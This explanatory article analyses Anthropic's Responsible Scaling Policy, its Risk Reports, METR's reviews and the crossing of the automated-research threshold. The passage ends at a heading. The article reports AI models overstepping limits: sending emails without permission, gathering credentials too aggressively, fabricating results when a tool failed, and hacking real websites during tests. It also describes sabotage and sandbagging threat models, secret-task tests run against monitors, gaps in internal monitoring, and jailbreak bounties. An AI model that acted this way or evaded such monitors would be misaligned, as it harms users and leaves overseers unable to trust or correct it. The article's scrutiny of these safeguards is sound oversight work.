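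- **Checking the training data.** Anthropic ran a check on a representative sample, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. When it repeated the check on another sample, it again found nothing.
- **Interpretability.** Anthropic now includes this kind of evidence in its alignment assessments, and all its recent reports on new models feature it.
- **Testing the assessments.** Anthropic tried to find flaws in its alignment arguments using models trained to misbehave, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

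Anthropic said it wanted more time to consider which goals were most effective for alignment. That may be sensible, since a check that never finds anything new is a poor use of staff. But the last item is an important shortfall, because an assessment that can't catch a deliberately misaligned model is unlikely to catch one that is hiding its aims. Anthropic had written in February that it needed to do more of this testing, and it could have kept that part of the goal with a later date.

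This is also the clearest test of the rule against lowering goals merely because Anthropic missed them. The company didn't say it couldn't do the work, so it may have followed the rule. But any company can describe a missed goal as a change of priorities, and outsiders usually can't tell the difference. The rule would be stronger if it required Anthropic to meet a goal, or explain what the company lacked, before retiring it.

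Since 19 October, the retirement has left the Roadmap with no dated goal specifically for alignment, although according to version 3.0 the Roadmap should contain concrete plans in all four areas. Anthropic still carries out the assessments and has promised at least to keep updating the constitution. The "eyes on everything" goal should also help detect misbehavior by AI systems.

### Has the pressure worked?

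Anthropic has met most of its deadlines so far and has been fairly candid about the rest. It reported that it neglected physical security in the extreme-security trial and tested its alignment arguments less than it intended, which outsiders would probably not have known otherwise. That supports Karnofsky's view that people grade themselves more honestly when a bad grade doesn't have drastic consequences.

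It is harder to tell whether the Roadmap caused the work. Anthropic has an interest in cheaper and faster ways to find jailbreaks, so it might have automated its red-teaming anyway. The best sign of an effect is the new data retention project, which Anthropic says is based partly on the report it wrote for the Roadmap. But the project also counts against the theory behind the Roadmap, because Anthropic decided that a public deadline would not help once the work reached the stage that could inconvenience customers.

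Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic assesses itself applies to the Roadmap too, since the company both sets the goals and judges its progress. The postponement in May shows a drawback and a benefit of the minimum staff or budget they suggest. A fixed team for the extreme-security trial might have prevented Anthropic from moving people to more urgent security work. A minimum for all the goals together would have allowed that move but stopped the company from transferring the same people to a new product.

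Williams and Freund also see a real advantage over the old policy, which left ASL-4 safeguards undefined, because near-term goals at least let readers judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good Roadmap. He hopes that if several companies publish Roadmaps, outsiders will compare them and companies with weaker ones will have to improve them. This requires other developers to take part and depends on how much the public cares about the risks.

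Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and doubts that the plan is ambitious enough. He says the goals linked to automated AI research address theft, misuse and existing bad behavior, but not the main danger, that AI improves itself so quickly that people lose control. One of the two policy goals Anthropic added in October partly addresses this danger. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic will publish proposals for how governments could deal with the speed of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. Because an explanation is enough, Anthropic can hardly fail to meet this goal. The other goal, due on 15 December 2026, is a proposal on how governments can help independent evaluators work inside AI companies.

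Anthropic has not yet met the goals that would do most to control a dangerous model. In a post on Anthropic's August Risk Report, Mowshowitz gives an example of why "eyes on everything" matters. Models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its past tests. It evidently had the records, but nobody had looked at them closely enough. Automatic checking is supposed to solve that problem by January.

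The dates may be too late. Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the broad security improvements aren't due until July 2027. Anthropic chose dates it thought it could meet, and the goals don't require it to wait if systems that capable arrive first.

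## What do the Risk Reports say, and who checks them?

Under the old policy, Anthropic needed certain safeguards before it could go ahead with a dangerous model. Now it mainly has to explain its decision in a Risk Report, so a lot depends on how good the reports are and whether anyone outside the company checks them.

A Risk Report differs from a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each new model. A system card mostly describes what one model can do and how it behaves in tests. A Risk Report covers all the company's public models together, along with the safeguards around them, and estimates how much danger is left. In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to include:

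- the dangers it considered and how it chose them;
- the evidence about each model's abilities and behavior;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
- the remaining risk from each danger, and whether any model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds;
- whether the benefits justify the risks, and why;
- what has changed since the last report, including missed Roadmap goals.

A report must also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Version 3.0 required this for models that could pose significantly greater risks than the public ones, including any that Anthropic was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The current text requires Anthropic to include an internal model only if it significantly raises the risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic could therefore leave out an internal model that was more dangerous only in biology, although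 someone might still steal it.

### Between reports

Anthropic often releases new models between Risk Reports. If a new public model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must publish an analysis of how the model changes the risks. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model significantly raises the risks, it must publish such an analysis within 30 days.

Originally, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report. Under version 3.3, it compares the model with every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public, including in a system card. This avoids repetition, but each analysis raises the standard of comparison, so several small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them requiring an update before the next full report.

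### Approval and redaction

Anthropic's experts draft the report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers". Version 3.1 changed how Anthropic uses internal feedback, and the current text calls only for "comprehensive internal feedback", which Anthropic may use to improve the report. It no longer specifies that reviewers must be separate from the people who wrote the report.

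Anthropic can remove material from the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or to avoid helping attackers. Since version 3.4 it has had to disclose every redaction and try to give a brief reason. It had already done this in the first report, where one of eight ways an attacker might get help with a weapon appears only as "[redacted]".

Version 3.4 also limited the full text to a group of at least 200 employees. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. But the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full text.

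### The first report

The first Risk Report, which came out with version 3.0, covers the policy's four dangers and concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. These are Anthropic's own judgments:

| Danger | Has a model crossed the threshold? | Does Anthropic meet its recommended standard? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI systems | Yes | Yes | Very low but not negligible |
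| Automated research | No | Not yet needed | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Possibly | Yes | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | No | Not yet needed | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic says each rating holds both for the risk its own models add and for the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

The report also explains why the policy no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Neither the policy nor the announcement gave a reason. Anthropic argues that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more than work on nuclear and radiological ones, where the main obstacle is access to materials. It says it is still working with the Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

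### Could the model be sabotaging Anthropic?

In the longest section, on sabotage, Anthropic mainly argues that Opus 4.6 very probably has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently. Anthropic gives three reasons: its training methods give a model little incentive to develop such goals, its tests found no sign of them, and the model isn't good enough at deception to hide them from those tests.

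The evidence for the third reason includes a test called SHADE-Arena, in which researchers tell a model to complete a second task secretly while appearing to work only on the first. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic says a score above 60 percent would clearly be concerning, but admits that the test is not strong evidence and has no human scores for comparison. Another test was meant to show whether a model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would catch it before release, but Anthropic had too little confidence in the result to use it.

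The company had also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to behave oddly. In one exercise, an automated audit identified the problem in seven of ten cases. One of the three it missed involved deliberately poor work on research, known as sandbagging. These exercises used weaker models than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not repeated all of them with its latest models and tools.

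Opus 4.6 did misbehave in smaller ways. It sometimes sent emails without permission, collected login credentials too aggressively, or made up results when a tool failed. Anthropic attributes most of this to the model trying too hard to finish tasks and sees no sign of a hidden plan.

Anthropic calls its safeguards against sabotage "relatively modest". For most employees who use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, an AI monitor checks at least 10 percent of prompts after the fact. A person must review code before it enters a shared codebase. Limits on outgoing data make it harder for a model to copy its own weights to another server. The monitors don't cover every internal use, and Anthropic had not tested the monitoring system from end to end. It doesn't monitor specifically for sabotage when customers use its models.

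The report covers eight ways that sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, such as inserting security flaws for a later model to exploit or corrupting that model's training data. Anthropic thinks sandbagging on safety research would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. That would still be a serious delay if nobody noticed it.

The overall argument is reasonable for a model that makes many mistakes, because such a model would probably give itself away before it could carry out a complicated plan. But the argument will be less convincing for better models, and Anthropic lists developments that would call it into question, including a large improvement in reasoning and an "egregiously misaligned" act by a model that had passed its audit.

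The report also covers two less familiar models. One, which Anthropic uses for safety tests, is a version of Opus 4.6 that rarely refuses requests. It was much more willing to cooperate when told it had already copied its weights out of the company. The other is a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work. It cooperated with misuse more often than the ordinary model, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. Anthropic did not think either result significantly raised the risk of sabotage.

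### Could it replace Anthropic's researchers?

Anthropic claims that Opus 4.6 is far from being able to do all the work needed to advance AI, but the automated tests could no longer establish this. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 was supposed to show that it lacked an entry-level researcher's ability.

Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. None thought it likely that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it couldn't manage a week of loosely defined work or judge which tasks mattered most to the company. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Anthropic lists only continued tests of the models' abilities and goals as safeguards against this danger, because it thinks the models' limitations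 are enough protection for now.

### Weapons

For known weapons, the argument depends on the safeguards, since Anthropic can't tell whether its models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic assumes that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The most dangerous jailbreak would therefore work on all the relevant questions without making the answers worse. Anthropic had found no public jailbreak of this kind since it introduced its stronger filters in May 2025. More than 100 people a month were looking for weaknesses through its bug bounty, which pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. They and other testers found some, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

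Some customers can use the models without the filters. Anthropic had allowed up to 10,000 exemptions at one large life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere, as well as access for government users with security clearance. In 2025 it had presented searching past conversations for jailbreaks as part of its defenses, but it had since put less effort into this because the results weren't useful enough.

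Novel weapons received the highest risk rating, but had the fewest safeguards designed for them. On questions about engineering harmless biological agents, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. But in a trial where experts used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, their plans averaged 5.6 critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the dangerous ability. Specialists who questioned the model over two days found it good at summarizing research and generating ideas quickly, but said it invented citations and often couldn't tell a promising idea from an implausible one.

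Anthropic had not extended its filters to every use that might help with novel weapons, because broader filters could also block valuable medical research. It isn't sure that any way of making the risk from these weapons very low would do society more good than harm. It had removed some dangerous material from the training data, but thinks a skilled thief could plausibly restore the missing knowledge by training the model further.

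### Do the benefits justify the risks?

Anthropic concludes in two sentences that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and its position as a leading developer lets it do useful things. It does not estimate the value of the benefits or say how high the risk would have to be to change its conclusion.

Anthropic also discusses how to balance safety with its business in the section on benefits. It wants to carry out safety practices "as well as we can while remaining competitive as a frontier AI company", and so make them cheap enough for others to adopt. This offers little guidance on what to do if a necessary safeguard would make Anthropic uncompetitive, which was the problem with the old pledge.

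Some of the benefits cited are also only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. They include discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits and literature search tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks. These benefits are real, but they are hard to weigh against even a small chance of catastrophe without some estimate of either.

Anthropic cautions in the report that even if its own models are safe, it may help less careful developers build dangerous ones sooner. Those developers can train their models on Claude's answers, in violation of Anthropic's terms, or learn from leaked methods. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole field. Speeding up the field could be the company's largest effect on the world, but Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether this is good or bad overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research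 and regulation, but might preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian governments.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that finding.

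A heavily redacted report on a less capable model therefore needs no outside review, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and an openly published report on a highly capable model doesn't need one either. The second exemption makes some sense because anyone can review a report that omits nothing important, though outsiders would still have no right to question Anthropic's staff.

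In the policy, Anthropic gives only one reason for requiring so little: there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review, so it is treating the practice as an experiment. Karnofsky's worries about secrecy and conflicts of interest are also reasons to require little. But METR had reviewed a trial report for Anthropic before version 3.0 came out, so the company could probably have promised at least one review a year.

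Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on business from AI companies wouldn't qualify. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of those people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company.

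Anthropic sends reviewers the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and may criticize anything else about Anthropic's conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, provided each part goes to at least one of them.

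Version 3.2 gave the trust a larger role. The trust can now request a review of all or part of any report, regardless of what the models can do, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly on training, tests and safeguards, which should help them decide when to request a review. But the review can be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewer thought.

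### What METR found

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. It covered only the danger of AI systems acting against people's wishes. They described it as practice for possible future obligations under the policy and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR both reviewed it. According to Anthropic (2025), both reviewers could read the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, and the company made some changes in response to their reviews.

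METR then reviewed two parts of the February report. The first covered sabotage, which Anthropic had also published as a separate report with nearly identical text. On 12 March, METR (2026) released one review of the original version and another of a revised draft. It recommended reading the review of the original because that showed its view of the report as Anthropic had submitted it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes the evidence as generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

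METR was much more critical of the section on automated research. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of the staff survey because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the questions were poorly worded. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no when it summarized the results.

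METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether a model could automate research completely. A model that only sped up research a great deal could also contribute to the danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR took account of changes Anthropic planned to make in a second review, but still thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

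Neither review was required, because Anthropic had judged that none of its models was highly capable. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting criticism it could have avoided. But it had already released Opus 4.6, and METR's criticism of the research section came more than ten weeks after the Risk Report. Anthropic says it is working to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, which would give outsiders more chance to influence a decision. METR's two reviews covered neither kind of weapon, including the one where Anthropic later found a large gap in its safeguards.

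### How the ratings changed

In April, Anthropic published a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which covered only the risk that the model would act harmfully on its own. Anthropic said the model appeared to be "the best-aligned model that we have released to date" but could still sometimes behave in concerning ways, as Opus 4.6 could.

The second full Risk Report followed on 14 August. It has 186 pages and describes the situation as of 15 July. A new rule in version 3.4 lets Anthropic stop adding developments up to 30 days before publication, so that it has time to be thorough, and 15 July was the earliest cutoff the rule allowed. Claude Opus 5 came out after that date, so the report did not have to cover it.

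*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the changes, notes that two of the four ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". One of them, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about the risk. In some of these tests, models had broken into real websites. This is close to the kind of event that Anthropic said in February would cast doubt on its argument.

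The other was for known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had discovered that some of its filters were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this happened on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges.

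The February report was therefore wrong about one of its main safeguards. Its list of exemptions left out these people, who outnumbered the largest group of exempt users at any company by about five to one. Anthropic had also described regular tests of whether the filters worked the same way on its own service and on two cloud platforms, but these evidently missed the problem. A reviewer who had only the company's description might have missed it too, and would have had a better chance of finding it with a list of every route to the models and the ability to test each one.

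The August report also disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release it but was not slowing its AI development in general. Anthropic might never have mentioned Model 2 publicly without the rule on internal models.

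Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be useful, but changed his mind after reading this one. Some of its contents alarmed him, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He added that this assumed the company wasn't leaving out the worst. METR later examined Anthropic's treatment of AI-accelerated research.

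## What happened when AI began to speed up Anthropic's own research?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, the most demanding in the policy. The company's promises to delay and its duty to accept outside review both depend on this threshold, so the announcement was the first serious test of version 3.0.

Anthropic singles out AI research because progress there could quickly bring on the other dangers. Models that help build better models might soon produce one that can design weapons or deceive its overseers, before anyone has the safeguards ready. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point, but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are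 prepared for.

The industry-wide recommendations are also strictest here. In the current policy, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue that neither attackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The evidence about the models' own goals has to meet a very high standard, because by then AI systems may have done much of the research behind the risk assessment and could have tampered with it.

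### How the threshold moved

Version 2.2 had two levels, one for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job and one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the second, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said in April that it meant the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, two such years of progress would happen in one, for a combined gain of 81 times.

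Researchers would need far more than double their usual productivity to achieve this. If computing power still only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the other 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally. In that simple model, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own estimate is 4 to 9 times as much labor at the start, and perhaps 10 times after several months, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

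The clarification made a big difference because, on the looser reading, Anthropic might have been at the threshold when it published the policy. In the company's February survey, the median estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6 had already doubled the staff's productivity.

Version 3.1 gives two ways to cross the threshold. In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase, rather than more staff or computing power.

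In July 2026, version 3.4 added a second comparison. To cross the threshold, progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose Anthropic's models used to improve by at most 10 points a year on some scale of ability. New ideas have since become harder to find, so the pace would fall to 5 points without AI, but with AI doing much of the research, it stays at 10. Anthropic could have crossed the threshold under version 3.1, because 10 is twice 5, but version 3.4 also requires progress to reach 20 points a year.

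Anthropic explained that in such a case there could be good reason to expect the pace to stay the same, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The change has some merit, because a company can measure its past pace but can only guess how fast it would have gone without AI. But the company in the example depends on AI for half of its progress, which creates opportunities for sabotage whether or not the overall pace rises. The pace could also jump with little warning if whatever was slowing progress went away.

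Both revisions made the threshold harder to meet than it would have been under the looser readings. Four months after the second revision, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold anyway, which makes it less likely that the company revised the threshold to avoid meeting it.

### What METR found inside the company

The best public evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave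 it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate does not cover loosely defined work, which Anthropic's staff had named as a weakness of Opus 4.6 in February.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned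 to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Outsiders could not easily have seen the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear only when internal models are included.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. METR's figures imply that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, according to calculations in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

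Taken at face value, these estimates give a split result under version 3.4. Progress is about twice as fast as before, which roughly meets the threshold when measured against the earlier pace. But if AI multiplies the pace by only 1.7, progress is somewhat less than double what Anthropic would have made without it. The estimates are uncertain enough that either result could be wrong. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

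Another question under version 3.4 is whether the trend is likely to lead to still faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra points out that AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace, because returns diminish and the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate.

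### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's findings did depend on the redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

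The explanation is reasonable, because competitors would want details of how a company doubled its pace of research, and a leak could speed up the whole field. But readers have to take a lot on trust, including the reasons for METR's guess that AI is the main cause. The hidden material might not settle the matter either. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

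### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed the public claims in Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reported less confidence in that rating than before, because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests of research tasks.

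The private text was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the text's central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private text that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

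A difference of 0.03 means nothing when the uncertainty is this large, so METR was right that the public wording gave a false sense of distance from the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

The wording affected whether outside review was required. If Anthropic had concluded in August that one of its models crossed the threshold, and if the redactions met the policy's definition of significant, the company would have had to get outside review of the whole Risk Report and ask for public comments within 30 days. METR's voluntary review covered only the section on automated research and came out twelve weeks after the report.

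In May, METR criticized the first Risk Report for overlooking a large speed-up short of full automation, and recommended that Anthropic publish more leading indicators. By August, Anthropic was discussing that kind of speed-up and had at least one such indicator, but the public version did not show how close it was to 2.

The closest Anthropic has come to a public answer is a statement about later models. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch in early November that its current models had not crossed the threshold. The statement came three days before METR's review appeared, and it doesn't explain why the public and private versions of the August estimate differed in tone.

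### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had filed an S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares what it wrote there with its other statements:

- **Early November.** In an amended S-1, Anthropic writes that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November.** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
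- **10 November.** In a second amendment, it says it has determined that it has met the threshold. It bases this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it has observed from current models.

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this, because Anthropic can cross the threshold either by observing a doubled pace or by expecting one.

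Anthropic acted as a careful company should when it declared the threshold met before the evidence was conclusive, even though this was costly to tell investors just before a stock offering. The disclosure may also have been legally prudent, since a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, condemned the company for racing toward AI that can build itself.

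But the basis for the determination reveals a gap in the policy. Anthropic concluded that the pace of its research as a whole crosses the threshold, while the policy's firmest duties apply to individual models. A model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not publicly concluded this about any model it has built.

### The safeguards that are due

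The policy lists what Anthropic "will" do at this threshold but sets no deadline. All of these steps overlap with work the company had already planned, mostly for its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

| Planned safeguard | State of the work in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete "moonshot" research on security | One prototype built; trial of extreme security "broadly achieved" |
| Central records of all critical AI development, checked by AI | Unfinished; due 1 January 2027 |
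| Alignment assessments, including tests of the auditing methods | Assessments continue; Anthropic did less testing than it intended |
| Internal search for jailbreaks that beats the bug bounty | Finished 6 October |
| Risk Reports on all this, with outside review | METR reviewed one section of the August report |

Anthropic had therefore met the threshold before most of the safeguards were fully in place. The most important unfinished safeguard is the central record-keeping, because as models do more of the research, there is a growing danger that an AI system will interfere with its successor's training. Only the jailbreak goal was clearly complete, and it concerns filters that block help with weapons, not interference with training.

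None of this obliges Anthropic to stop. The list describes work Anthropic plans to do, and the same table says the company can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. The stronger standard, which includes security near RAND SL4, is only a recommendation unless one of the promises that depend on competitors applies.

### Is outside review now compulsory?

Anthropic probably has not yet had to get a full review, which is required when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a highly capable model. The August report came out before the November determination, and if Mythos 5.2 is not highly capable, a report that covered no stronger model would not trigger the requirement.

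The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If it covers one of the future models that Anthropic has in mind, outside review will almost certainly be required, since the company is unlikely to publish the details of its research methods. Anthropic could also treat the November determination as enough to require review. The list of planned safeguards supports that reading, because it promises outside review at this threshold without mentioning redactions or highly capable models. However, Anthropic describes the list as a summary of commitments elsewhere in the policy, and the detailed rule is narrower.

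A required review would be broader than METR's in the fall, because it would also cover the sections on weapons. But reviewers still couldn't publish confidential details, so the public might see little more of the evidence than it does now.

### Does the promise to delay apply?

Anthropic has promised to delay if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The November determination makes it likely, though not certain, that the first condition is met. Anthropic expects future models to meet the threshold, and had said shortly before that this might happen "imminently". But the sentence in the S-1 does not identify a model or a date.

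The second condition is the main obstacle. METR's figures measure how quickly Anthropic has improved relative to its own past. They don't establish a lead, because a company can accelerate while it is behind. The slower trend across all developers is also weak evidence of a lead, since rivals' best models may be unreleased too. Mowshowitz considers the acceleration consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, which suggests that at least one competitor may be close. If so, Anthropic would lack the "clear evidence" it needs, and the promise would not apply.

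Anthropic has not said publicly whether it has such a lead. This is the most important missing information, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether the promise is in force. The company might reasonably keep its intelligence about competitors secret, but it could announce its conclusion without revealing the evidence.

Anthropic described its November pretraining delay of at least six weeks as voluntary. A delay under the promise would instead last until Anthropic could make its safety argument or lost its lead. Six weeks might be enough for some useful work, but hardly enough to achieve security against the most capable states.

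### What version 2.2 would have required

The old threshold measured growth in effective compute relative to 2018 to 2024, so METR's estimate can't be applied to it directly. The current threshold is probably at least as hard to cross, because its baseline is the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, while the old baseline was an average.

More importantly, the old policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to show that a model was well short of the threshold. It would have struggled to show this for Mythos 5.2, about which it was uncertain, or for the July models, which METR thought might already have crossed a threshold at least as hard to reach. If Anthropic had failed to show it, version 2.2 would have called for protecting the weights from theft by states and for other ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic never wrote.

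Anthropic would have had to stop training models at least as capable as the one it couldn't protect, unless it found temporary measures that gave the same assurance. It could instead have used the escape clause if a competitor was at or near the threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's leaders might also have found reasons to conclude that the models were well short of the threshold. Karnofsky had felt pressure to reach that kind of conclusion under the old policy, and an estimate that ranges from 1.3 to 3 is wide enough for such pressure to affect the result. Version 3.4 probably made it easier for Anthropic to say that it had met the threshold, because doing so didn't require it to halt anything.

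## Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's board approved version 3.0, as the old policy required, so the company did not violate its own rules when it dropped the pause pledge. But people can promise more than a document requires of them. Suppose a landlord tells a new tenant that the rent will stay the same, although the lease allows increases. If the tenant moves in because of this and the landlord then raises the rent, the landlord has broken a promise without violating the lease.

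Whether something similar happened here depends on four questions:

- What did Anthropic and its employees say about the pledge?
- What could a reasonable listener conclude from it?
- Did anyone act on that belief?
- If people took the pledge to be firmer than it was, did Anthropic correct them?

### "Very clear"

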